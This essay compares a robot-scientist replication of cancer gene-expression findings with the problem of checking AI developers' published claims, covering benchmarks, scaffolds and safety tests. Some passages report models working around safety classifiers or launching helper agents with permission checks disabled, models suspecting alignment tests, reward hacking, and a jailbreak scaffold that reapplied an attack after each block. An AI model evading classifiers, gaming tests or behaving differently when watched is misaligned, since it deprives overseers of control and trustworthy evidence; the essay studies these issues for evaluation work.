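In MCF7 cells, 20 of the 21 significant changes that Team 2 found were falls, an odd pattern that Eve's totals don't show. The team agreed with the source paper in all 12 cases where the paper reported a fall, but in only one of the six where it reported a rise. In MDA-MB-231 cells, the same team found 11 rises and eight falls, and its results matched the published direction in only seven of 16 cases.

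The drugs may have lowered most of these genes' expression in MCF7. But the same pattern would appear if a fault in those experiments, such as an unsuitable reference sample, lowered the measurements regardless of the drug. A control gene whose expression rose under treatment would also make the target gene seem to fall. Either fault would make statements about falls appear confirmed and statements about rises appear refuted. Ten of the 21 confirmed statements rest on Team 2's MCF7 results alone, and nine of those are about falls. The fall in PTEN with resveratrol is less open to this objection, because Team 2 also found it in MDA-MB-231, where most of its significant changes were rises.

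The tilt matters for the two findings that Roper and colleagues call serendipitous. The text-mining software wrongly extracted statements that silibinin, a compound from milk thistle, lowers the expression of the genes PTEN and uPA. Human readers could not find either statement in the source papers, but Team 2 measured a significant fall in the expression of both genes in MCF7 cells. The PTEN result has the smallest p-value in the table, equivalent to 15 falls in 15 measurements. Roper and colleagues argue from these cases that machine errors can lead to lucky discoveries. The falls are unlikely to be due to chance if the measurements were independent, but both come from the set of experiments in which nearly every measurement showed a fall. Repeating the measurements with a different control gene would be sensible before treating either result as a discovery.

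Statements extracted by mistake could also have served as a check on the method. Six statements had no recorded published direction, and Eve's result agreed with the direction the software had assigned for four of them, about the same rate as for statements the papers did contain. Six cases are too few to support a conclusion, but a larger batch of invented statements would have shown how often Eve confirms something that nobody has found.

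Roper and colleagues also claim new knowledge in two cases where the original paper had reported a non-significant fall in a gene's expression. In Team 2's experiments with Eve on MCF7 cells, 4OHT significantly lowered the expression of AKT1, a gene associated with tumour cells' survival, and curcumin significantly lowered that of PDK1. Roper and colleagues count the first result as reproducible and the second as robust, although neither original paper had established the effect.

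Some of the confirmed results make biological sense. Fulvestrant raised the expression of the gene ERBB3 in MCF7 but had no significant effect on it in MDA-MB-231, which lacks the oestrogen receptor. Roper and colleagues make the same point about letrozole, another breast cancer drug, and the gene for the progesterone receptor. This is modest support for the results, because 39 of the 43 repeatable statements had a significant result in only one of the two cell lines, whatever the drug.

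### Why a failure does not refute the original

Roper and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the statements that Eve failed to confirm. One sentence in their paper reads as if failure "does prove" that a statement is not reproducible or robust, but they evidently meant "does not prove", since they go on to list other possible explanations. These include errors in Eve's own results, differences in the cells or the protocol, and the assumption that protein and RNA levels rise and fall together.

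There is strong evidence that cells from the same line can respond differently to the same drug. *Genetic and transcriptional evolution alters cancer cell line drug response* (Ben-David, Siranosian and colleagues, 2018) compared 27 strains of MCF7, most of them unmodified. PTEN was deleted in 17 strains and intact in the other ten. Some strains had gained copies of ESR1 and others had lost them. The cells took between 22 and 78 hours to double in number, depending on the strain. Of 321 drugs tested, 55 strongly inhibited at least one strain, and 48 of those 55 had almost no effect on at least one other. A re-run in MCF7 may therefore use cells that respond to a drug differently from those in the original paper.

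Even cells bought from the same source can behave differently. Kleensang, Vantangoli and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells*, describe two US laboratories that bought vials from one lot and grew them with identical protocols. Oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, made the cells at Brown University multiply but had no significant effect on those at Johns Hopkins. The difference persisted when the laboratories exchanged cells. The standard identity test found nothing wrong, but a more detailed genetic comparison traced most of the differences to the original frozen vials. MCF7 may be especially unstable. *Genomic and phenotypic stability of fusion-driven pediatric sarcoma cell lines* found much less variation among strains of a childhood cancer line than among strains of MCF7. Roper and colleagues name one supplier for their MCF7 cells in the results section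 and another in the methods section, so the origin of Eve's strain is unclear.

Dose and timing could explain some of the reversals. Eve tested every drug at 10 micromolar for 24 hours. *PTEN Mediates the Antioxidant Effect of Resveratrol at Nutritionally Relevant Concentrations* reports treating MCF7 cells with resveratrol at 1 nanomolar, one ten-thousandth of Eve's dose, and measuring some effects after 48 hours. A compound could plausibly act through PTEN at a dose people get from food but lower PTEN expression at a much higher dose.

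A drug can change the amount of a protein without first changing the activity of its gene. In *Histone deacetylase inhibitor, Trichostatin A induces ubiquitin-dependent cyclin D1 degradation*, Alao, Stavropoulou and colleagues (2006) found that trichostatin A, a drug of the same class as SAHA, made cyclin D1 break down rapidly in MCF7 cells, before the activity of its gene, CCND1, fell. If one laboratory had measured the protein soon after treatment and reported a decrease, and another had measured RNA at the same moment and found no change, both would have been right.

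These differences also make some confirmations more informative. If an effect appears in different cells, with a different dose and a different kind of measurement, it probably does not depend on the details of the first experiment. The robust category is valuable for this reason, but only when a statement's match with the literature is not due to chance or biased measurements.

### What readers can check

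Roper and colleagues acknowledge that the study's automation was limited, that its choice of protocols and cell lines was narrow, and that its statements were simpler than the more qualified findings papers usually contain.

The published results also omit effect sizes. The PCR calculation gives the factor by which expression changed, but the table reports only a direction and a p-value. Consistent changes of a few per cent and of tenfold would look the same in the table, although the difference would matter a great deal to a doctor or drug developer.

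King's group has since turned to other work. In a 2026 Robohub interview, *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, King describes Genesis, a newer system the group is using to run larger numbers of experiments on yeast as a first step towards understanding human cells. He does not mention further re-tests of published findings.

Roper and colleagues offered their data and code only on request, while Danchev and colleagues put theirs in a public archive. To learn whether the falls in MCF7 came from the drugs or from the control gene, a reader would have to ask Roper's team for the individual readings, including those for the 31 statements without a significant result.

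## Choosing the claims and wording them so that a test can decide them

Every statement in the Eve study had the form "a drug raises or lowers the expression of a gene". Few sentences in a system card are that simple. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages and mixes test scores with judgements about risk, descriptions of safeguards and accounts of how the model behaved in use. Before re-running anything, an outsider has to pick out single assertions that a test could support or contradict, and record what each test would require.

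### How many claims outsiders can check

In *From Claim to Check*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhury asked whether outsiders could validate AI developers' claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury assessed 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using a six-field reproducibility rubric. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation. An outsider can deal with ambiguous wording without help, by choosing one reading and stating it, but usually needs the developer's help when protocol details or access are missing.

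Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if its 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The figure also measures how well developers describe their tests, not how often they are right, since a claim nobody can check may still be true.

A larger audit for the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found a similar problem. Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by the benchmarking project HELM. Mahule judged 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits used different rubrics and different kinds of document, so the gap between 21% and 38.1% is hard to interpret.

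### Tracing a score to a test

A claim can be ambiguous even when it gives a number and names a benchmark. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracing every reported score through five levels. Its example is the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

| Level | Meaning | Entry for the GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
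| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Anthropic's system card shows why these details matter. ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the model rebuilds computer programs, has 200 tasks, but Anthropic left out 34 with unreliable tests and dropped the six-hour time limit. It had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark. It also replaced the model that grades DRACO, a test of research reports, because the original was no longer available. DRACO's makers had found that the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points. Anthropic discloses these changes and may have had good reasons for them, but an outsider who ran the public version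 of any of these benchmarks would be testing a different claim.

Reuel and colleagues also built software that flags missing settings. For any score, it checks for the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, it also checks for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these fields. For agents, the plan and the limits were always missing. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers' entries had none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' had 16.6% of them on average.

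These percentages probably overstate how much developers leave out. Reuel and colleagues use a database of results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so a blank field may mean only that nobody copied the information across. Anthropic, for example, gives its standard settings for capability tests in a note under a summary table, where software could easily miss them. A person reading the original document may be able to fill in more of the card.

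### What a re-run can decide

Some claims go beyond what was tested. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a score on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. A re-run can check whether a model refuses 94% of a set of harmful requests, but not whether 94% is enough, which depends on how much harm the remaining 6% could do and how much risk is acceptable.

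Even among claims about what a model does, the evidence needed varies.

| Claim | What would support it | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores N on benchmark B | A similar score with the stated settings | A clearly different score with those settings |
| The model can do X | One genuine success | Nothing conclusive, since the test may have been too weak |
| The model cannot do X | Failure despite strong efforts to make it succeed | One genuine success |
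| The safeguards withstand attack Y | Failure by capable attackers with enough time and money | One successful attack |
| The model does not tend to do Z | A low rate across many realistic situations | A rate above a stated limit |
| Training did not reward Z | Complete training records with no such reward | Training records that show such a reward |

In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI sorts claims into three types: that a system can do a kind of task when the set-up draws out its best performance, that one system outperforms another under the same conditions, and that a system's safeguards are sufficient against a given attack. OpenAI says in a footnote that it does not try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment or propensity (what a model tends to do). The playbook also has no category for claims about training.

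A claim that compares two systems should state the conditions for both. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Including the times makes the claim more precise than the scores alone would. But the times come from simulations, so an outsider who timed real runs might get different figures without contradicting OpenAI.

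**Claims that a model can do something.** OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in "many well-protected systems". One verified success would show that the model can do this at all. To test the whole claim, an outsider would have to decide which systems count as well protected, how many are "many", and which tools are the right ones. If the model then failed, OpenAI could reply that the tester had not done enough to draw out its full ability (poor elicitation). OpenAI might be right, so the claim should specify the budget and scaffold with which the model is supposed to succeed.

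Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so evaluators give the model safer proxy tasks. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three assumptions that must hold for failure on such tasks to be reassuring. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant way to cause harm, a model that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the dangerous task, and the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability. They think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. They see no clear way to do so for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human had considered.

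An outsider can re-run only the proxy tasks. A testable version of the claim would be that the model scores below a stated threshold on named tasks with a given budget. A score above that threshold in a re-run would undermine the evidence for Anthropic's judgement, but the judgement could still be right.

Anthropic wrote that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". No single test could contradict this, because the wording allows for both failed and successful attacks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). This would remain true even if an outsider found one the next day, because it describes only what Anthropic had found. A re-run could decide, for example, the claim that five experienced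 testers, with 100 hours each, cannot get the model to answer more than 2% of a fixed list of harmful requests.

Claims about tendencies usually concern a rate, and low rates take a lot of testing to confirm. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, during use inside the company, worked around safety classifiers or started helper agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent completions would be (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. An outsider would need about 30,000 completions with no cases to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. Those completions would also have to resemble the work of Anthropic's staff, because the rate may be different for other tasks.

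A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In an experiment described by OpenAI, the research organisation Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it does not hide its abilities. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. A re-run could reproduce the good behaviour and still not show how the model acts when it does not suspect a test.

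An outsider cannot decide claims about training by testing the finished model. Suppose a developer claims that training never rewarded reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut without doing the intended work. A model that takes shortcuts in a re-run may have picked up the habit without any direct reward, and if it takes none, later training may have removed a habit that earlier training rewarded. To check the claim, an outsider would need to inspect the training tasks, the rules for scoring them and records of the model's attempts. Sometimes the developer has not checked either. Anthropic, for example, notes that the training data for Mythos 5.1 may include some of the papers behind a mathematics benchmark, and that it has not verified this.

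### An index card for one score

Anthropic writes that "Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0" and gives Fable 5.1's score as 55.8% in the same sentence. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so each score is a separate claim and needs its own card. This card covers Fable 5.1, the version on general release.

| Field | What Anthropic states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
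| Model version | Claude Fable 5.1, final snapshot | What happened when safeguards blocked a request |
| Task set | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | Nothing |
| Scaffold | Claude Code in "bare" mode | The version of Claude Code |
| Sampling settings | Defaults | The numerical values |
| Budget | Maximum thinking effort, 15 attempts per task, context window of at most 1 million tokens | The exact context window, and the tokens and money spent per task |
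| Computing environment | Containers, with extra memory and processing power for a few tasks | The company or software that provided them |
| Metric | Average score over 990 attempts | Nothing |
| Value | 55.8% | Nothing |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 1.6 to 2 points | The exact figure for Fable 5.1 and how Anthropic calculated it |

The missing information about blocked requests could matter. In a test of several agents working together on ProgramBench, Anthropic let an older model, Claude Opus 5, take over whenever safeguards stopped Fable 5.1. Opus 5 completed at least one step in 72% of attempts, but under 1% of all steps. Anthropic does not state whether it used the same arrangement for Terminal-Bench. It writes that the choice of provider for the computing environment may still affect a few Terminal-Bench tasks, but much less than in earlier versions of the benchmark.

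Some of the other blanks may make little difference. Anthropic compares its own scores for two older models with those on the public leaderboard, which also used Claude Code. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's test and 51.8% on the leaderboard, while Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. Testers can evidently get close to Anthropic's numbers on this benchmark without a complete card.

A card for Fable 5.1's result on SWE-bench Pro would have more serious gaps. Anthropic gives a score of 81.2%, averaged over five trials, but the entry doesn't state the scaffold, the number of tasks or the margin of error. The missing scaffold could matter, because Zhang and colleagues cited a gap between scaffolds on this benchmark.

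The difference between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 would need a third card. Their scores differ by 5.1 points, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is between 2.3 and 2.8 points. The evidence that Mythos scores higher is therefore weaker than it looks from the two percentages alone.

A card should also record the date and version of the source document, because developers revise them. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the model's system card that it had updated some alignment evaluations and put the new results in an appendix. An outsider who used the new evaluations to check the original scores would be comparing results from different tests.

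### Which claims to test

The Eve team chose its statements partly by price and availability, so its sample was biased. An outsider who tests only AI claims that involve public tasks and an affordable model will have the same problem. Those claims are the easiest to check, so developers may take more care over them.

Random sampling avoids this bias, provided that someone first lists all the claims. If half of 50 randomly chosen claims were confirmed, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. But most of the sampled claims would probably be minor. The capabilities summary table in Anthropic's system card has 14 rows of scores, many covering several models, while the judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low" takes up one sentence. A random draw would rarely pick that sentence, although it matters far more to the decision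 to release the model.

The alternative is to begin with the claims a developer relies on when deciding to release a model. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these are the hardest to reproduce. They rate reproducibility as high for ordinary machine-learning results, low for safety benchmarks and near zero for conclusions about systemic risk. These ratings are their own judgements, but Mahule also found weaker support for safety claims than for other claims.

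In the data from Reuel and colleagues, the developer was the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but both can be correct. Anyone can run a public safety benchmark, while a developer's judgement about catastrophic risk may rest on private tests.

An outsider who chooses claims by how much they matter will find many that no available test can decide. The results should list these as undecided. If the outsider replaces them with claims that are easier to test, the sample will no longer represent the claims that matter most, and readers will not learn how much of the developer's case for release outsiders cannot check.

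Developers could also choose the claims themselves. They know which tests an outsider could run and can supply the materials, but they also know which results are likely to hold up. Developers can influence what a test contains, too. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. The institute found a jailbreak that worked across those requests, but if the safeguards had held, the result would have applied only to requests that OpenAI had selected.

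A sensible compromise is to test every claim that bears on the release decision, along with a random sample of the rest. Suppose a system card contains 200 claims, of which 20 bear on release. An outsider tests those 20 and confirms 8, then tests 30 of the other 180 and confirms 24. The raw total is 32 out of 50, or 64%, but this gives the release claims too much weight because all of them were tested. If the 80% rate in the sample holds for all 180 other claims, about 144 of them would be confirmed, and the estimate for the whole document is (8 + 144) / 200, or 76%. The outsider should report the 40% rate for the release claims separately, since the 76% would hide it.

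This design depends on a complete list of claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, include a "claim inventory" of every safety claim about a highly capable model, with its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it and the sources of uncertainty. A developer could publish the same kind of inventory with a system card. Outsiders would still have to compare the inventory with the card's full text, because a developer could leave out a weak claim or word it so vaguely that no result would count against it.

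## Copying the original set-up or applying one standard set-up

Once an outsider has chosen a claim and settled its wording, the main design choice is whether to copy the developer's test or use a standard one. A close copy follows the developer's protocol as exactly as possible. A standard set-up applies one protocol to every claim or model, whatever the original tester used, as Roper and colleagues did with Eve. In the Eve study's terms, a close copy tests whether an AI claim is reproducible, and a standard set-up usually tests whether it is robust.

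### Close copies in cancer biology

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to copy experiments closely in Eve's field. In 2013 its researchers set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers, choosing experiments that supported each paper's main conclusions. They wrote out every protocol and analysis plan, asked the original authors for comments and missing details, and submitted the plans to the journal eLife as Registered Reports. Under this arrangement, laboratory work could begin only after reviewers had accepted the plan, and eLife asked the reviewers of the finished studies to disregard whether the results matched the originals.

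By 2020 the researchers had completed about a quarter of the experiments.

| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Selected | 193 |
| In a plan submitted for review | 97 |
| In an accepted plan | 87 |
| Started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The first obstacle was missing information. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that none of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough to repeat. Even the better descriptions left out details such as reagent catalogue numbers or cell density. The researchers also needed the original data to work out how many samples would give them at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They found some public data for four experiments and got raw or summary data from the original authors for another 58. For the remaining 131, they had to estimate the data from the published graphs and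 images.

The original authors were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments but gave no help with about a third. How much help the replicators requested explains little of the difference, since its correlation with helpfulness was only −0.20. Even willing authors could not always provide materials. One team agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but more than a year later the institutions had still not completed the legal agreement, and the replicators made the plasmid themselves.

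A full protocol was often not enough. Of the 76 experiments started, 51 needed changes to the accepted plan, and the researchers made all the necessary changes for only 21. In one brain cancer experiment, at least 80% of the cells had to carry an added gene before the main test could begin. The researchers tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but stopped when they could not reach 80%. They had not tested the original finding, so their failure does not count directly against it.

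In a separate paper on the results, the project's researchers reported that, of the 112 effects they could judge by five common criteria, 46% met at least three of the criteria. For effects that the original papers had reported as positive, the median effect size was 85% smaller in the replications. The 46% can't be compared with Eve's 30% to judge which method confirms more results, because the two projects tested different papers and defined success differently. The difference in effort is clearer. A close copy took an average of 197 weeks from when the paper was chosen to when the finished study was accepted, and cost about $53,000 per experiment.

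### Agreeing on the test in advance

The extra effort should make a failure easier to interpret, because a close copy leaves fewer differences to blame, though people can still find some. In one of the project's studies, the replicators tested how sensitive cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, are to a class of drugs. They could not get all of the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. The reviewers did not object when they read the plan. After the results differed from the original, reviewers argued that the cell lines might be responsible and asked the replicators to call the result "inconclusive". The replicators discussed the possibility in their paper but refused to use the label. Because the plan was public, readers could see that the objection had come only after the results.

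An outsider who re-runs an AI claim could protect the result in the same way, by sending the developer the planned scaffold, budget and scoring rule before the test and asking for objections. A developer that later blamed a low score on the scaffold would have to explain why it had not objected earlier. But the developer should not have a veto, because it could use it to block tests it expects to fail.

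Close copies should be easier to make in AI than in biology when the developer cooperates, because scaffolds and tasks are software that people can duplicate exactly, whereas cells change as they grow. But a close copy repeats the original tester's mistakes. If a benchmark lets the model look up the answers, an exact copy will give the same inflated score, and the matching scores will look like confirmation.

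### How often standard set-ups match developers' scores

On simple tests, a standard set-up gives about the same scores as developers report. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
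| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

The largest gap is 2.8 points, and sampling error could explain every gap. The published score is higher for six of the eight models, but the average difference across all eight is only 0.7 points. The Mistral score came from a third party whose result the company endorsed, so seven of the eight published scores are self-reported.

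This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, though it covers only one model per developer and no models released after 2025. It is also an easy case for a standard set-up, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question in one step, without tools or a long record of earlier work. The two testers therefore have few settings that could differ.

Agents are a harder case. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 models with Simple Strands Agent, a scaffold they built at Amazon, on up to three of four benchmarks of software and command-line work. They ran each model five times per benchmark. For 66 combinations of model and benchmark, they could compare their score with a published one, in most cases from the developer. With this one scaffold, their score matched the published score in 44 cases (the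 published score fell within their 95% confidence interval) and exceeded it in 17. In the other five, it fell short by only 2 to 4 points.

Gupta and colleagues were studying scaffold design, so they reasonably counted higher scores as successes. Someone checking claims should treat the 17 higher scores separately. On Terminal-Bench 2, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.6% in Simple Strands Agent, compared with a published 47.6%. The higher score would support a claim that the model can score at least 47.6%, but it would not reproduce that figure. If a developer had argued that the model was safe because it scored below 50%, the new result would undermine the argument.

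The 44 matches also vary in strength. On Terminal-Bench 2, which has only 89 tasks, most of the confidence intervals extend more than 4 points either way. GPT-5.2-codex counts as a match there even though it scored 4.1 points above the published result.

Some of the agreement on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, may be due to a fault in the test. In each task, a model must repair a software project as it stood on a certain date, but the public version of the benchmark includes the project's later history, which sometimes contains the repair itself. Gupta and colleagues removed the later history and ran the models again.

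| Model | Published score (%) | Score with later history (%) | Score without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 57.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 44.3 | 57.8 | 43.4 |

All three models are among the 17 that exceeded their published scores, and all three fell below those scores once the later history was removed. Most of the other models hardly changed, because they rarely looked at the history. The last column shows that an outsider should read a sample of the model's work even when the two scores agree. It does not establish that the published scores were too high, because the developers may have used the faulty version too.

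Simple Strands Agent is also only partly standard. Every model gets the same basic loop, but Gupta and colleagues adapted the tools and instructions to each family of models. For example, they told Claude models to make a large number of tool calls, because a numerical target discouraged them from thinking for too long before acting. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number, so Gupta and colleagues told them simply to use tools as much as possible. A completely uniform protocol is easy to describe but may treat some models unfairly, just as a single drug concentration may suit some cell lines and not others.

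### METR's fixed set-up

A standard set-up is most useful for comparing models with one another. METR, a US research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses one to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which amounts to assuming that

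odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon at 50% reliability, and *b* describes how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 1. The odds of success are then 4 to 1 (80%) for a task that takes a person 30 minutes, and 1 to 4 (20%) for one that takes eight hours.

To keep models comparable, METR uses the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting method for all the estimates it reports together, and a small set of reusable scaffolds. One scaffold is based on ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, takes an action and reads the result. According to OpenAI, when METR added tasks and moved its tests to different software, it announced the change and retested models in the new set-up. Otherwise, a newer model might have seemed better only because the test had changed.

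METR's method works well for studying trends and differences between models, but less well for checking one developer's published score. If the developer used a different scaffold and METR's result is lower, the two scores alone don't show whether the developer overstated the model's ability or METR's scaffold limited its performance.

### OpenAI's case against a standard scaffold

OpenAI accepts METR's method for comparisons but argues that a standard scaffold can understate what a model can do. Its main example is compaction. During a long task, an agent builds up more text than the model can take in at once. Compaction preserves the parts that still matter, typically by replacing earlier steps with a summary. OpenAI reports that compaction improves GPT-5.5's performance on the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. An evaluator whose standard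 scaffold lacked compaction would therefore underestimate the model. OpenAI calls avoidable weaknesses of this kind "a measurement failure".

OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, its own scaffold, because many users rely on it. OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models.

Evidence from outside OpenAI supports this argument. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT models tend to edit files with a particular command and format, and that performance depends on whether the set-up accommodates such tendencies. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but better when the same functions came as separate tools. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom scaffold that reapplied their jailbreak after each block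 and carried it through long conversations. A tester limited to a standard scaffold might have concluded that the safeguards were stronger than they are.

The argument is strongest for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testing such a claim with a weak scaffold produces false reassurance, which is worse than a low leaderboard ranking.

Still, the advice comes from the company under test, whose interests vary with the kind of claim. When an evaluator is looking for dangerous abilities, better elicitation tends to produce findings inconvenient for OpenAI, so its advice to try harder is fairly credible. In a comparison between companies, however, a high score is good publicity. OpenAI suggests that Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, could serve as the shared scaffold for models from different developers. But OpenAI builds Codex with its own models in mind, and GPT-5.5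 scored higher on Terminal-Bench in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2. It would be better to use several scaffolds from different makers, fixed in advance, which OpenAI's playbook also allows.

OpenAI's advice on safeguards warns that a test with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. This is true if no real attacker would spend that much, but the warning also gives a company a way to dismiss a successful attack afterwards. Before the test begins, the evaluator should decide how much time and money the imagined attacker has, and explain the choice.

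Using the developer's scaffold also makes the re-run less independent. If Codex had a fault that inflated scores, OpenAI's result and the outsider's would both be too high. The Eve teams took a similar risk by both using GusB as their control gene.

An evaluator can still take the advice, by running the test with and without the recommended feature and publishing both scores along with the advice. If compaction doubles a model's success rate, readers need to know that, whoever suggested using it. They also need the score without compaction to compare the model with older models that never had it.

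### When the model stays the same and the test changes

Most of this evidence concerns what models can do. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much safety benchmark scores change when only the test conditions change. The study tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, the refusal of harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance, asked the models the questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

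| Set-up | How the model answers | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | In one step | 75.9 |
| ReAct | In a loop, with a few simple tools | 75.1 |
| Critic | With a review by a second copy of the model and one chance to revise | 75.0 |
| Map-reduce | By splitting the question into parts, answering them separately and combining the answers | 68.6 |

ReAct and the critic made almost no difference on average, while map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, partly because it changed the questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model usually left out the answer options when it split a question into parts. When Gringras restored the options for five of the models on 200 questions, four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. The lower score is therefore poor evidence that map-reduce makes a model's values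 worse, though a company that runs a model this way would still get the worse answers.

The averages hide large differences between models. When the set-up changed from direct answering to map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 but rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Opus's lead shrank from 38 points to 2.4. Using either set-up as the standard would have met the usual rule for a fair comparison, which is to treat both models alike, but evaluators who chose different set-ups would have drawn very different conclusions.

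Gringras ran a smaller experiment on question format, using 220 questions and five of the models. Each question appeared once with answer options and once without.

| Benchmark | With options (%) | Open-ended (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| General knowledge | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

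The first three rows give the share of safe answers, and the last gives the share of correct ones. On sycophancy, the form of the question changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 did best with options (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), and Opus 4.6 did best without them (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

These gaps reflect changes in both question format and scoring, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Some of the difference may come from a more lenient judge. The sycophancy result also rests on only 70 questions. Whichever change is responsible, an outsider who alters the format or the scoring in a re-run can move the score by more than the difference between two competing models.

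Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software and then tested it as one of the six models, which could have biased the results. With Opus excluded, the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points, so the main finding does not depend on that model. The scaffolds were simple and written for the study, so commercial products may behave differently. Gringras did not test for scheming or dangerous knowledge, and the same numbers may not apply there.

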